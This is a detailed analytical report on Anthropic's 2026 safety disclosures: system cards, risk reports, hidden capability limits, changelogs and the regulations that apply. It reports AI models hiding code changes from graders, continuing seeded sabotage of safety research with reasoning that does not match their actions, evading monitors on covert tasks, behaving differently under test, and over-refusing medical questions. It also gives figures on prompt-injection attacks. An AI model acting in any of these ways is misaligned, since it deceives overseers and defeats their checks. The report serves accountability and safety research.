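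Anthropic uses public tests of this kind, such as MASK, which checks whether a model will say something it believes is false when a user or its instructions pressure it. The results show no sign that Sonnet 5.5 had learned the answers, and it did worse than the older Sonnet 5. But a reader comparing the two would still want to know how much of the test each had seen.

Stanford awards a point to companies that measure the overlap between their training data and every capability test they report, and explain their method. A common method is to search the training data for runs of words from the test, although this can miss translations and paraphrases. None of the 13 companies earned the point. A company that checked only its most important tests would also get zero, so the score doesn't mean Anthropic did no checking. Anthropic's entry gives no figures and, unlike most of the others, doesn't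 explain why.

Anthropic's 2026 reporting on contamination is mixed. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found leaked answers online during BrowseComp, a problem related to contamination, but CAISS found less reporting on contamination in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card than in earlier ones. Anthropic also gave Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose solutions it could access, and measured how often it used them without telling the user. Sonnet 5.5 did this less often than Sonnet 5 and slightly less often than Opus 5.5. This test measures honesty and doesn't show how much the training data overlapped with other tests.

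### Rewards and written reasoning

Claude models can write out their reasoning before they act. Safety researchers read this text, or have another AI model read it, to look for signs of deception. Its value as evidence depends on how the model was trained.

In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards a model for some outputs and not others. Suppose a model writes down a plan to cheat on a programming task. If the grader penalises the plan, the model can earn more reward either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Its written reasoning looks equally clean in both cases. If the grader evaluates only the finished program, the model has less reason to hide its plan, although it may still do so.

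In its 2026 tests, Anthropic gave each model a job plus a harmful second task, such as opening a backdoor to a computer, and measured how often the model completed the harmful task without an automated monitor noticing.

| Model | Monitor could read the reasoning | Reasoning hidden from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Almost never succeeded | Succeeded 6% of the time on one test |
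| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Almost never succeeded | Less often than Opus 5.5, more often than Sonnet 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | Succeeded 49% of the time on the same test as Haiku |

Haiku's 6% is low partly because the model often declined to try. The near-zero results when the monitor could read the models' reasoning are some evidence that these models still write down what they are doing, since a model that had learned to hide its plans should have done better. But a model might be more open about a task that testers assigned than about a plan of its own.

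To judge this, a reader needs to know whether any rewards depended on the reasoning, how much of the training used such rewards, and whether Anthropic intended it. The Transparency Hub's summaries of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 don't include this information. They describe the later stages of training only as making the model an effective assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, so a reader has to look in the full cards.

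Two of the points Anthropic lost in Stanford's index, for training stages and objectives, are the most relevant to whether rewards shaped the model's reasoning. Anthropic won a point for letting users see that reasoning, which it said it needed to summarise only about 5% of the time. Seeing the reasoning is useful to users, but it doesn't show them whether rewards shaped it.

Anthropic has disclosed other awkward facts about training. It wrote in the Claude 4 card that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell a model to misbehave. It found the mistake while investigating a problem with the model's behaviour, and thought the omission was only part of the cause. In 2026, it reported that Claude had sometimes hidden code changes from an automated grader during training so that its work would pass. When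 Anthropic later asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise records of such sessions, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. Both disclosures help readers interpret the safety results and would be of little use to a competitor.

### Do the reasons for silence hold up?

Other developers' disclosures are a partial test of Anthropic's commercial argument. The table shows the share of points several companies earned in three parts of the 2025 index.

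| Developer | How it acquired data | Size and make-up of data | Compute and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM is the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, and it gives outside parties such as auditors access to the data. But IBM has less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and it wasn't competing to build the world's most powerful model. It also sells mainly to businesses and uses openness as a selling point, contrasting Granite in its advertising with models "trained on pirated data".

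DeepSeek and Meta are closer comparisons. DeepSeek disclosed how long its final training run took, what hardware it used and how its teams shared computing power. Both companies disclosed the size of their training data, and Meta estimated its training emissions at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. So a serious competitor can publish at least some of these facts. But both companies release their models' weights, which reveal a model's size and structure, so they have fewer secrets to protect. Overall, both scored lower than Anthropic.

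Anthropic's silence is normal among companies that keep their strongest models closed. Google disclosed slightly more about training, and OpenAI disclosed less. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to use the most of it. This fits Anthropic's argument that the information is commercially valuable, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that nothing forces the largest companies to publish it.

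Anthropic probably has a legal reason too, though it didn't give one in its answers on training data. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage AI companies from discussing their data, and note that Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A list of datasets would show other authors and publishers where to look for their work. But European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

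These reasons are strongest for named datasets, the exact mix of sources and the amount of compute, and much weaker for the facts that matter most to interpreting a safety test. Disclosing a 1.6% overlap between the training data and a particular test, or whether rewards depended on the model's written reasoning, wouldn't show a rival how to build Claude or help an author prove infringement. Anthropic could let an auditor calculate the overlap figures from the data under a confidentiality agreement, so that outsiders wouldn't have to take Anthropic's word for them.

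## Weaknesses reported without emphasis and the unannounced limit on Fable 5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, 2026, is 319 pages long. Many readers will stop at the two-page executive summary or the launch announcement, and most customers probably read neither, so facts published in the card may not reach the people they affect. Critics accused Anthropic of placing bad results in the card beneath reassuring summaries. They also objected to a safeguard that the card disclosed but that users could not see working.

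### CAISS's comparison of the cards

In July 2026 CAISS, the Norwegian centre, published its comparison of how transparent and verifiable this card was relative to earlier and rival ones. The team couldn't have tested the models at the time. According to Simula, an emergency US export-control directive had barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them, and Anthropic had responded by shutting both models down worldwide.

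One of CAISS's main findings was that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods. Others need very large computing budgets or settings that aren't available through the public API, the interface developers' programs use to reach the model.

The card supports this. Anthropic gives many scores, including those for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, only for Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use. Cost is an obstacle even for tests of Fable 5. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long engineering problems, allows 20 hours per task, so five attempts at each could take 1,700 hours.

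Other results are easier to check. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran its own benchmark on Fable 5 and reported the score itself. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic used agent software that anyone can download. The benchmark's maintainer had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the same software and got 81%, while Anthropic got 83% for that model. The similar scores are reassuring about Anthropic's setup, but they are weaker evidence for Claude's own score.

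CAISS found similar practices across the industry. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5 card, which identifies the tested models only as "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". OpenAI's API offers dated versions, so an auditor can't tell which of them produced the published safety scores.

CAISS rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on comparisons with competitors' models and on disclosure of contamination. In its Terminal-Bench comparison, for example, Anthropic reported its own result for GPT-5.5 and also the slightly higher 83.4% that the model scored with OpenAI's Codex software.

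CAISS thought Anthropic was still ahead of its rivals on contamination but had become less open about it. In the SWE-bench section, Anthropic refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for its memorization screening, but that card covers an earlier model. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on newer data, the old screening can't show how many of the answers were in Mythos 5's training data.

### Checking the regressions

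CAISS's most serious charge is that Anthropic reported regressions, areas where the new model does worse than an older one, without emphasis and beneath a reassuring headline. CAISS called this the clearest sign that the card made the model look better than the evidence did. It gave three examples, some more convincing than others.

The most alarming weakness is that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model as an AI research agent in two ways. In one, the model started the work itself and never sabotaged it. In the other, which produced the figure, the testers wrote the beginning of the record so that the model appeared to have already started undermining the research, then measured how often it continued.

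Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. So "seven times" is correct for Mythos Preview but too low for the Opus models. Simula's summary also makes the result sound worse than it was, because it leaves out that the testers had started the sabotage.

The institute was unsure what the result meant for ordinary use but considered the increase noteworthy. A model might drift into minor misconduct while working and then persist with it. When the testers' record included reasoning, Mythos 5's reasoning also failed to match its output in 69% of the cases where it continued, compared with 68% for Mythos Preview. The institute treated this mismatch as covert behaviour.

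Anthropic gave no hint of this in the launch announcement, where it wrote that the level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That accurately described the results of a different test, Anthropic's automated audit. The executive summary makes much the same comparison and doesn't mention the 14% figure, which appears on page 130. CAISS's criticism is fair here, though its own summary also needed a qualification.

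The second example is prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against each model when it could reason before acting and had its safeguards on.

| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.41% | 0% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
| Using a web browser | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
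| Using a web browser, updated safeguards | 0% | 0% | 0.08% |

Anthropic called Fable 5 its most robust generally available model against these attacks. The coding and computer use figures support that, because Opus 4.8 did much worse and the public never had access to Mythos Preview. The browser figures don't support it, because with the safeguards in use at release, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 13 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.8.

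Anthropic gave these numbers in full and said it had built better safeguards in response and planned to deploy them. But the executive summary covered only coding, computer use and a record result on an outside benchmark. Someone choosing a model to browse the web would have needed the browser table. The problem seems to have been short-lived. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

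The executive summary also places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding safety tests. This is true of prompt injection but not of malicious requests to write code. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of those, while both older models refused about 95%. However, it was more willing to help with legitimate security work, completing 99.64% of those requests.

CAISS's third example, the handling of self-harm, is its weakest. In long conversations, Mythos 5 responded appropriately 54% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points, so that gap could be due to chance. The gap to Sonnet 4.6, which scored 74%, is harder to dismiss. These results are without a system prompt. With the system prompt Anthropic uses in its own app, Fable 5 reached 96%, higher than the two older models tested the same way.

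Anthropic disclosed this regression too, in the executive summary. It most affects users of other companies' products built on Claude, who depend on those companies to add similar instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to add them.

In one place, the summary is less reassuring than the rest of the card. Anthropic calls the risk from misalignment "low" in the summary and "very low", though higher than for earlier models, in a later chapter. An attempt to make the model look good would probably not have produced that mismatch. Loose drafting of a very long document at least partly explains it.

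### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic added programs called classifiers to detect requests on certain subjects. It openly sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, but it differently treated requests about building advanced language models, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train a model across many computers.

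Anthropic wrote in the original card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. jc-aiwiki, a site with personal notes on that card, lists the methods as changes to the prompt, steering vectors and a form of fine-tuning. Steering vectors push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, and the fine-tuning adjusts a small number of its weights.

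The user saw an ordinary answer with no warning. An engineer who received faulty training code might have blamed the model, the prompt or their own work, and spent days looking for the cause.

In *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, Goldman (2026) described the disclosure as a paragraph buried in the card. That is a little harsh, since the section on new safeguards begins on page 13 of the revised card and critics found the original passage within hours of the release. Moving it to page 1 wouldn't have solved the main problem, which is that users who know Anthropic weakens some answers still can't tell which ones without a notice on the answer itself.

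Anthropic's reason was that AI models were becoming able to speed up AI development. In the revised card, it said it didn't want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit would stop the companies most willing to break that rule. A hidden limit is also harder to get around, because someone who sees a refusal can rephrase the request until it works.

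### Failure or block

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, objected that outside evaluators could no longer tell whether the model had failed a task or been blocked from doing it. Suppose Fable 5 could solve 60% of a set of AI research tasks, and the hidden limit halved its success rate on a third of them. An outsider would measure 50%, the same score a weaker model with no limit could get. More attempts or better tools wouldn't reveal the difference.

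Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which suggests that few ordinary customers would get worse service. The estimate doesn't address Kapoor's criticism, because it averages over everything people ask Claude. Someone testing whether the model can speed up AI research would send many of the affected requests, and would get the least reliable results on one of the abilities that matter most for safety.

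Visible safeguards don't cause the same confusion. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88%, although they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 triggered a safeguard in 20.9% of its runs, and Opus 4.8 finished those runs. Because Anthropic could count the interrupted runs, readers can see why the scores differ.

### The protest and the new design

Critics were angry about both the secrecy and the limit itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly released models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else.

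Anthropic backed down on secrecy the day after the release. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. Howard's objection still applied, because other researchers could not use the best model for this work.

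Anthropic revised the card on June 11. Under the new design, Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal. Developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

The change log at the front of the card lists these revisions, but the original passage is gone. A later chapter still briefly describes the first version as a modification of Claude's capabilities while it was running. Anthropic adds there that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with apparent distress, and that the version it launched did not increase such distress.

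Even when blocks are visible, evaluators have to choose what to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how some tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others scored the whole product, including refusals and answers from Opus 4.8. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable. To separate the models' answers, evaluators using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also had to find the separate log entry that recorded each switch.

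A visible refusal can also be hard to explain. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused to answer standard medical exam questions and to diagnose ordinary inherited metabolic diseases. Anthropic had described its biology safeguard as aimed at content that could help malicious actors. The study couldn't determine from outside whether the safeguard was catching far more than Anthropic had described or something undisclosed was causing the refusals. Researchers can exclude a visibly blocked request from a capability score, but they can't tell from the block alone whether the safeguard works as Anthropic describes.

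Fable 5.2, released in November, still passes flagged requests to another model, and Artificial Analysis labels its scores accordingly.

### Did the Opus 4.8 card reassure too much?

A June 2026 critique of the Claude Opus 4.8 card makes a broader version of CAISS's complaint. Its author argues that Anthropic expresses more confidence in some of its verdicts than its methods can support, including the "very low" rating for misalignment risk and the decision not to write a new risk report. The author considers the card unusually thorough and honest, and doesn't argue that the model is unsafe.

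Much of the critique concerns the alignment tests. The author points out that some of a model's reasoning may never appear in the text that Anthropic monitors. During training, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying its grader in unintended ways in about 0.1% of episodes, while Anthropic found signs of such behaviour in the model's internal activity in about 0.5%. The comparison is rough, since the higher figure depends on the prompt and includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless.

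The author also worries that models behave better when they recognise a test, and that Anthropic relied on an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, to run and score many of the tests. Models with similar training may miss the same problems. Outside testers reduce this risk, but they covered fewer scenarios.

The critique's claim about prompt injection is easier to check. When Opus 4.8 was operating a computer, an attacker with 200 tries broke through in 57% of scenarios even with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. According to the critique, Anthropic answered that safeguards close the gap.

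The later Fable 5 card allows a comparison of Opus 4.8 with and without those safeguards:

| Opus 4.8, reasoning before acting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer: successful attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Operating a computer: scenarios broken at least once | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Using a browser: successful attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Using a browser: scenarios broken at least once | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |

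The critic is right about computer use, where the safeguards stopped fewer than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and didn't reduce the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually won. In a browser, they stopped nearly everything. A general statement that safeguards close the gap would therefore be true only for browser users.

The computer-use result is uncertain, though that doesn't show that the safeguards worked. The test had only 14 scenarios, so 57% means eight of them and 14.3% means two. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. Anthropic also let the attacker practise on the same scenarios, which a real attacker usually couldn't do.

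VentureBeat reported the same 57.1% for the older Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.7 may have been the exception, although Anthropic may have used a different attacker for that test. VentureBeat also presented Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such figures, and a rival that published nothing would have been much harder to criticise.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz read the card more favourably. He judged everyday safety at least as good as in Opus 4.7 in all key respects and thought it fair for Anthropic to skip a new risk report. He noticed the same decline on prompt injection and computer use, and suspected that Anthropic had caused it by removing some training to make the model more honest. If so, the trade-off may have been sensible, but customers who let the model operate their computers needed to know about it.

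In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The critic had been right to doubt the earlier rating, but Anthropic changed it because of those incidents rather than the flaws the critic had found in the tests.

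## When the documents appear and what the law requires

Anthropic publishes a system card on the day it releases a model. The risk report usually comes later, and outside reviews of that report come later still. The table gives the dates for five releases and the delays from each release date. "Outside review" here means METR's published reviews of risk reports, not the tests that outsiders contribute to the cards.

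| Model | Release | System card | Risk report | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | May 22, 2025 | Same day | October 28, 2025 (159 days) | October 28, 2025 (159 days) |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Same day | February 10 (5 days) | March 12 (35 days) |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | Same day | None of its own; general report on August 14 (78 days) | October 20 and November 5 (145 and 161 days) |
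| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Same day | August 14 (66 days) | October 20 and November 5 (133 and 149 days) |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | Same day | August report, 87 days before release | Only of the August report |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the Claude 4 report as practice for possible future duties under the RSP. The Claude 4 report covered only misalignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already out when the report was published, but was too new to be included.

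The wait was shortest for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote in the card that it had already prepared a sabotage report and would publish it shortly after the launch. The *Sabotage Risk Report* came out five days later. A document published after a release may therefore still have informed the decision to release, if the company already had it. METR's review came a month later, too late to have informed that decision.

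When Fable 5.2 was released, the latest evidence in the August report was almost four months old. Anthropic's schedule is one report every three to six months, so the next is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027.

### The August 2026 report

The August report covered evidence up to July 15, and Anthropic published the report 30 days later. METR published its review of the misalignment section on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research on November 5, 67 and 83 days after the report. Readers therefore waited 97 and 113 days from the evidence cutoff for an outside opinion. In that time, Anthropic released Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

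Mowshowitz wrote that a month between the evidence and the report would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Opus 5, for example, came out on July 24, nine days after the cutoff, and was already public when the report appeared without covering it.

The cutoff wasn't absolute, though. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of incidents that came to light after it. According to a letter from members of Congress, the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on July 23, eight days after the cutoff and two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, so Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated the risk "very low" for Opus 4.8 in May and Mythos 5 in June. Publishing a full risk report on release day wouldn't have revealed the incident, since nobody had yet looked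 at the transcripts.

The Opus 5 card is harder to excuse because it is dated July 24, the day after the review began. In it, Anthropic relied on its earlier assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the rating had risen from "very low" to "low".

### Why Opus 4.8 got no risk report of its own

The RSP doesn't require Anthropic to write a risk report for every model. Anthropic must publish an analysis of a new model's risks only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Opus 4.8 was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed seven weeks earlier in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 added no risk beyond what it had already described, apart from some changes discussed in the card.

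This reasoning works if the new model is no better at the dangerous tasks, no more likely to misbehave, no more widely available and at least as well protected. A model can be weaker on average without meeting all of these conditions.

Anthropic reported two dangerous-capability evaluations on which Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview. In one, a model designs DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thought its grading script had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That explanation is plausible, but if the script was wrong, the test can't show that Opus 4.8 is the weaker model either. The other was the RNA task, where Opus 4.8 had a small lead in predicting the whole set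 of sequences, scoring 0.786 against 0.768, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at designing new ones.

There was less evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical red-teaming on Opus 4.8. It inferred that the risk was no higher than for Mythos Preview because Opus 4.8 did no better overall on the automated biology tests, or on one organic chemistry test. Anthropic also ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials for biology, so readers of the card get only automated scores for Opus 4.8 and have to rely on human judgments of a different model.

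Opus 4.8 was also available to anyone, while only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic addressed the wider availability in the card with a five-page update, which added two ways a misaligned model could do harm: undermining research at other AI companies and undermining decisions in major governments. The update contained much less analysis than a risk report would.

To follow the whole argument, a reader needs the card, the April update on Mythos Preview, the February risk report and any corrections to them. In one important correction, three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

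The RSP had also changed since the Mythos Preview assessment. Anthropic printed the old and new definitions of CB-2 side by side in the Opus 4.8 card and called the change a clarification. The reasoning from that assessment still holds. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview fell short of the old, lower threshold, so a weaker model should fall short of both.

Skipping the report was defensible for weapons risks, because Opus 4.8 received the CB-1 safeguards anyway and expert time is scarce. It was less defensible for behaviour, because a less capable model can still be easier to manipulate, as Opus 4.8 was when operating a computer.

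The delay probably mattered more for Mythos 5. That model did advance Anthropic's frontier, so the company tested it afresh, with human experts as well as automated tests. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 verdict much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. But it put off a fuller discussion of the remaining risk from novel weapons to a "forthcoming Risk Report", which appeared in August, 66 days after the release.

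### What the changelogs reveal

Anthropic corrects its documents after publication and usually lists the corrections at the front. Some entries show exactly what changed, while others give only the location of the change.

| Document | Date of entry | Correction | Detail in the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 card | July 16, 2025 | Added footnote 28 | Location only |
| Claude 4 card | September 2, 2025 | Fixed wrong figures for "Impossible Tasks" | Neither the old nor the new figures |
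| Opus 4.6 card | February 10, 2026 | Changed an image-question score from 70.7% to 70.6% | Old and new figures |
| Opus 4.6 card | February 10, 2026 | Changed "models" to "frontier models" in a commitment | Old and new wording |
| Mythos Preview card | April 8, 2026 | Removed a quotation that came from Opus 4.6 | Section and reason |
| Mythos Preview card | April 8, 2026 | Corrected an outside evaluator's findings | Sections and reason, but not the findings |
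| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | June 25, 2026 | Changed alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" | Old and new wording |

The "Impossible Tasks" figures come from a test of whether Claude cheats on programming tasks it can't solve honestly. Anthropic had published the correct figures on August 5, in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, but left the wrong ones in the Claude 4 card for another four weeks. The changelog refers to a footnote for an explanation. Someone who had quoted the original figures would need an old copy of the card to know how far off they were.

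Anthropic did better with Opus 4.6. Its server still hosts both the first version of the card, which has no changelog, and the revised one. The changelog lists every difference between the two versions in the contents list and the account of the release decision.

One of those differences is the addition of the word "frontier." In the first version, Anthropic wrote that it had promised a sabotage risk report for all future models more capable than Opus 4.5. In the revision, it limited the promise to future *frontier* models above that level. The narrower wording could exempt a small, cheap model that surpasses Opus 4.5 after the frontier has advanced. Anthropic explained that it was restoring the language of the original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, in which case it would be correcting a misquotation. The entry gives both wordings, so readers can compare them.

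The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its summary of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. An outside evaluator's findings matter more than a tenth of a point on a benchmark, but the changelog doesn't show whether the correction made Claude look better or worse.

The uneven detail looks more like the lack of an internal standard than an attempt to hide things. Anthropic could fix it by quoting the old and new text in every entry and linking to the earlier version.

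An outside review can also reveal changes. METR reviewed the February 11 version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and a revised draft it received on March 3. METR expected the public report to change to match the draft, and included an appendix on how its two reviews differed.

### February's rating, revised in August

Anthropic made its most important correction in the August report, not in a changelog. It now rates the chemical and biological weapons risk its models posed in February as "low", instead of the "very low" it originally published. The misalignment rating moved between the same two levels, but that was a separate change. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with misalignment, as did most of the coverage.

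The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no alert reached a reviewer.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of these conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that other gaps of this kind had become more likely.

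ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called the revision a "quiet retroactive downgrade". "Quiet" is a little unfair, because Anthropic stated the new rating and the reason for it. But the correction took about six months to reach readers, and some of that delay was avoidable. The gap closed in April, presumably because Anthropic had found it. On May 28, in the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic still rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and referred readers to its most recent risk report for the reasons. Twelve days later, in the Mythos 5 card, it rated the same category "low but still not negligible", again for reasons in its most recent risk report. The newer model's greater ability may account for the difference. Neither passage mentions the contractor platforms.

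### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, such a company must publish a transparency report. The basic contents are modest:

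- the company's website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date, supported languages and types of output
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must add to its transparency report summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its published safety framework. A system card can serve as this report. Anthropic calls its framework the Frontier Compliance Framework, and in the Mythos 5 system card it assesses the model against both that framework and the RSP.

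The law sets a firm deadline but requires only summaries, not a full risk report, an outside review or a changelog. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

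A company may redact a document it publishes under the law when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This rule applies only to text that a company removes from a required document. A company that leaves an awkward detail out of a short summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. Most of the gaps that Anthropic's critics complain about, such as missing attempt counts and unexplained thresholds, are omissions of this kind.

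"Deploying" means making a model available to others, so a model that only the company's own staff use needs no transparency report. A large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Anthropic therefore went beyond what the law requires it to publish when its August report discussed Model 2, an internal model it doesn't plan to release.

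### What European regulators receive

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has signed the code. For the most capable models, a signatory gives the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the company puts the model on the European market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report at once.

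The office receives much of what outside critics have asked for:

- a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, including safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders had a say
- random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- available reports from independent evaluators

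The company can't redact this version unless national security law requires it to. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months, and sooner if it has reason to think the original justification has been seriously undermined. The discovery that weapons classifiers had been off for eleven months might well be such a reason.

The public is entitled to far less. A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the signatory can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act also requires the regulators to maintain confidentiality.

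European officials may therefore know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind about a model, while readers of the card have to guess. This knowledge lets officials check the company, but the public learns of it only if the regulators act.

### Publishing later, or in time for the release

There is a good case for periodic reports. A card covers one model at one point in time, while a risk report can cover models like Model 2 that will never have a card. As early as January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public release, and that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage the risk. Reporting later also allows more evidence to accumulate. Anthropic could correct its February rating only because it had found a fault that no pre-release test of a model would have revealed.

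Critics object that evidence published after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it. Anthropic can add safeguards to a released model or withdraw it, but it can't take back an answer that has already helped an attacker. This is why MCNAIR called for a full outside review with every major release, and why Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should at least request an outside review of the next risk report.

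The objection applies fully to METR's reviews, because METR produced them after the models were public. It applies less to Anthropic's own analysis, which may exist long before outsiders see it. Readers of a card can't tell how much of a later risk report the decision-makers already had, but Anthropic could state this in a line in each card.

Publishing a report before it is reviewed doesn't always get readers a reviewed one sooner. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) drew mostly on evidence up to August 20, sent out a draft for review, and published the report with METR's verdict 69 days after August 20. In 2026, readers got the report after 30 days but waited at least 97 for a review. The METR team that now has access similar to an employee's could shorten that wait, because it can examine the evidence while Anthropic is still writing the report.

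## Redactions in risk reports and what outside reviewers could see

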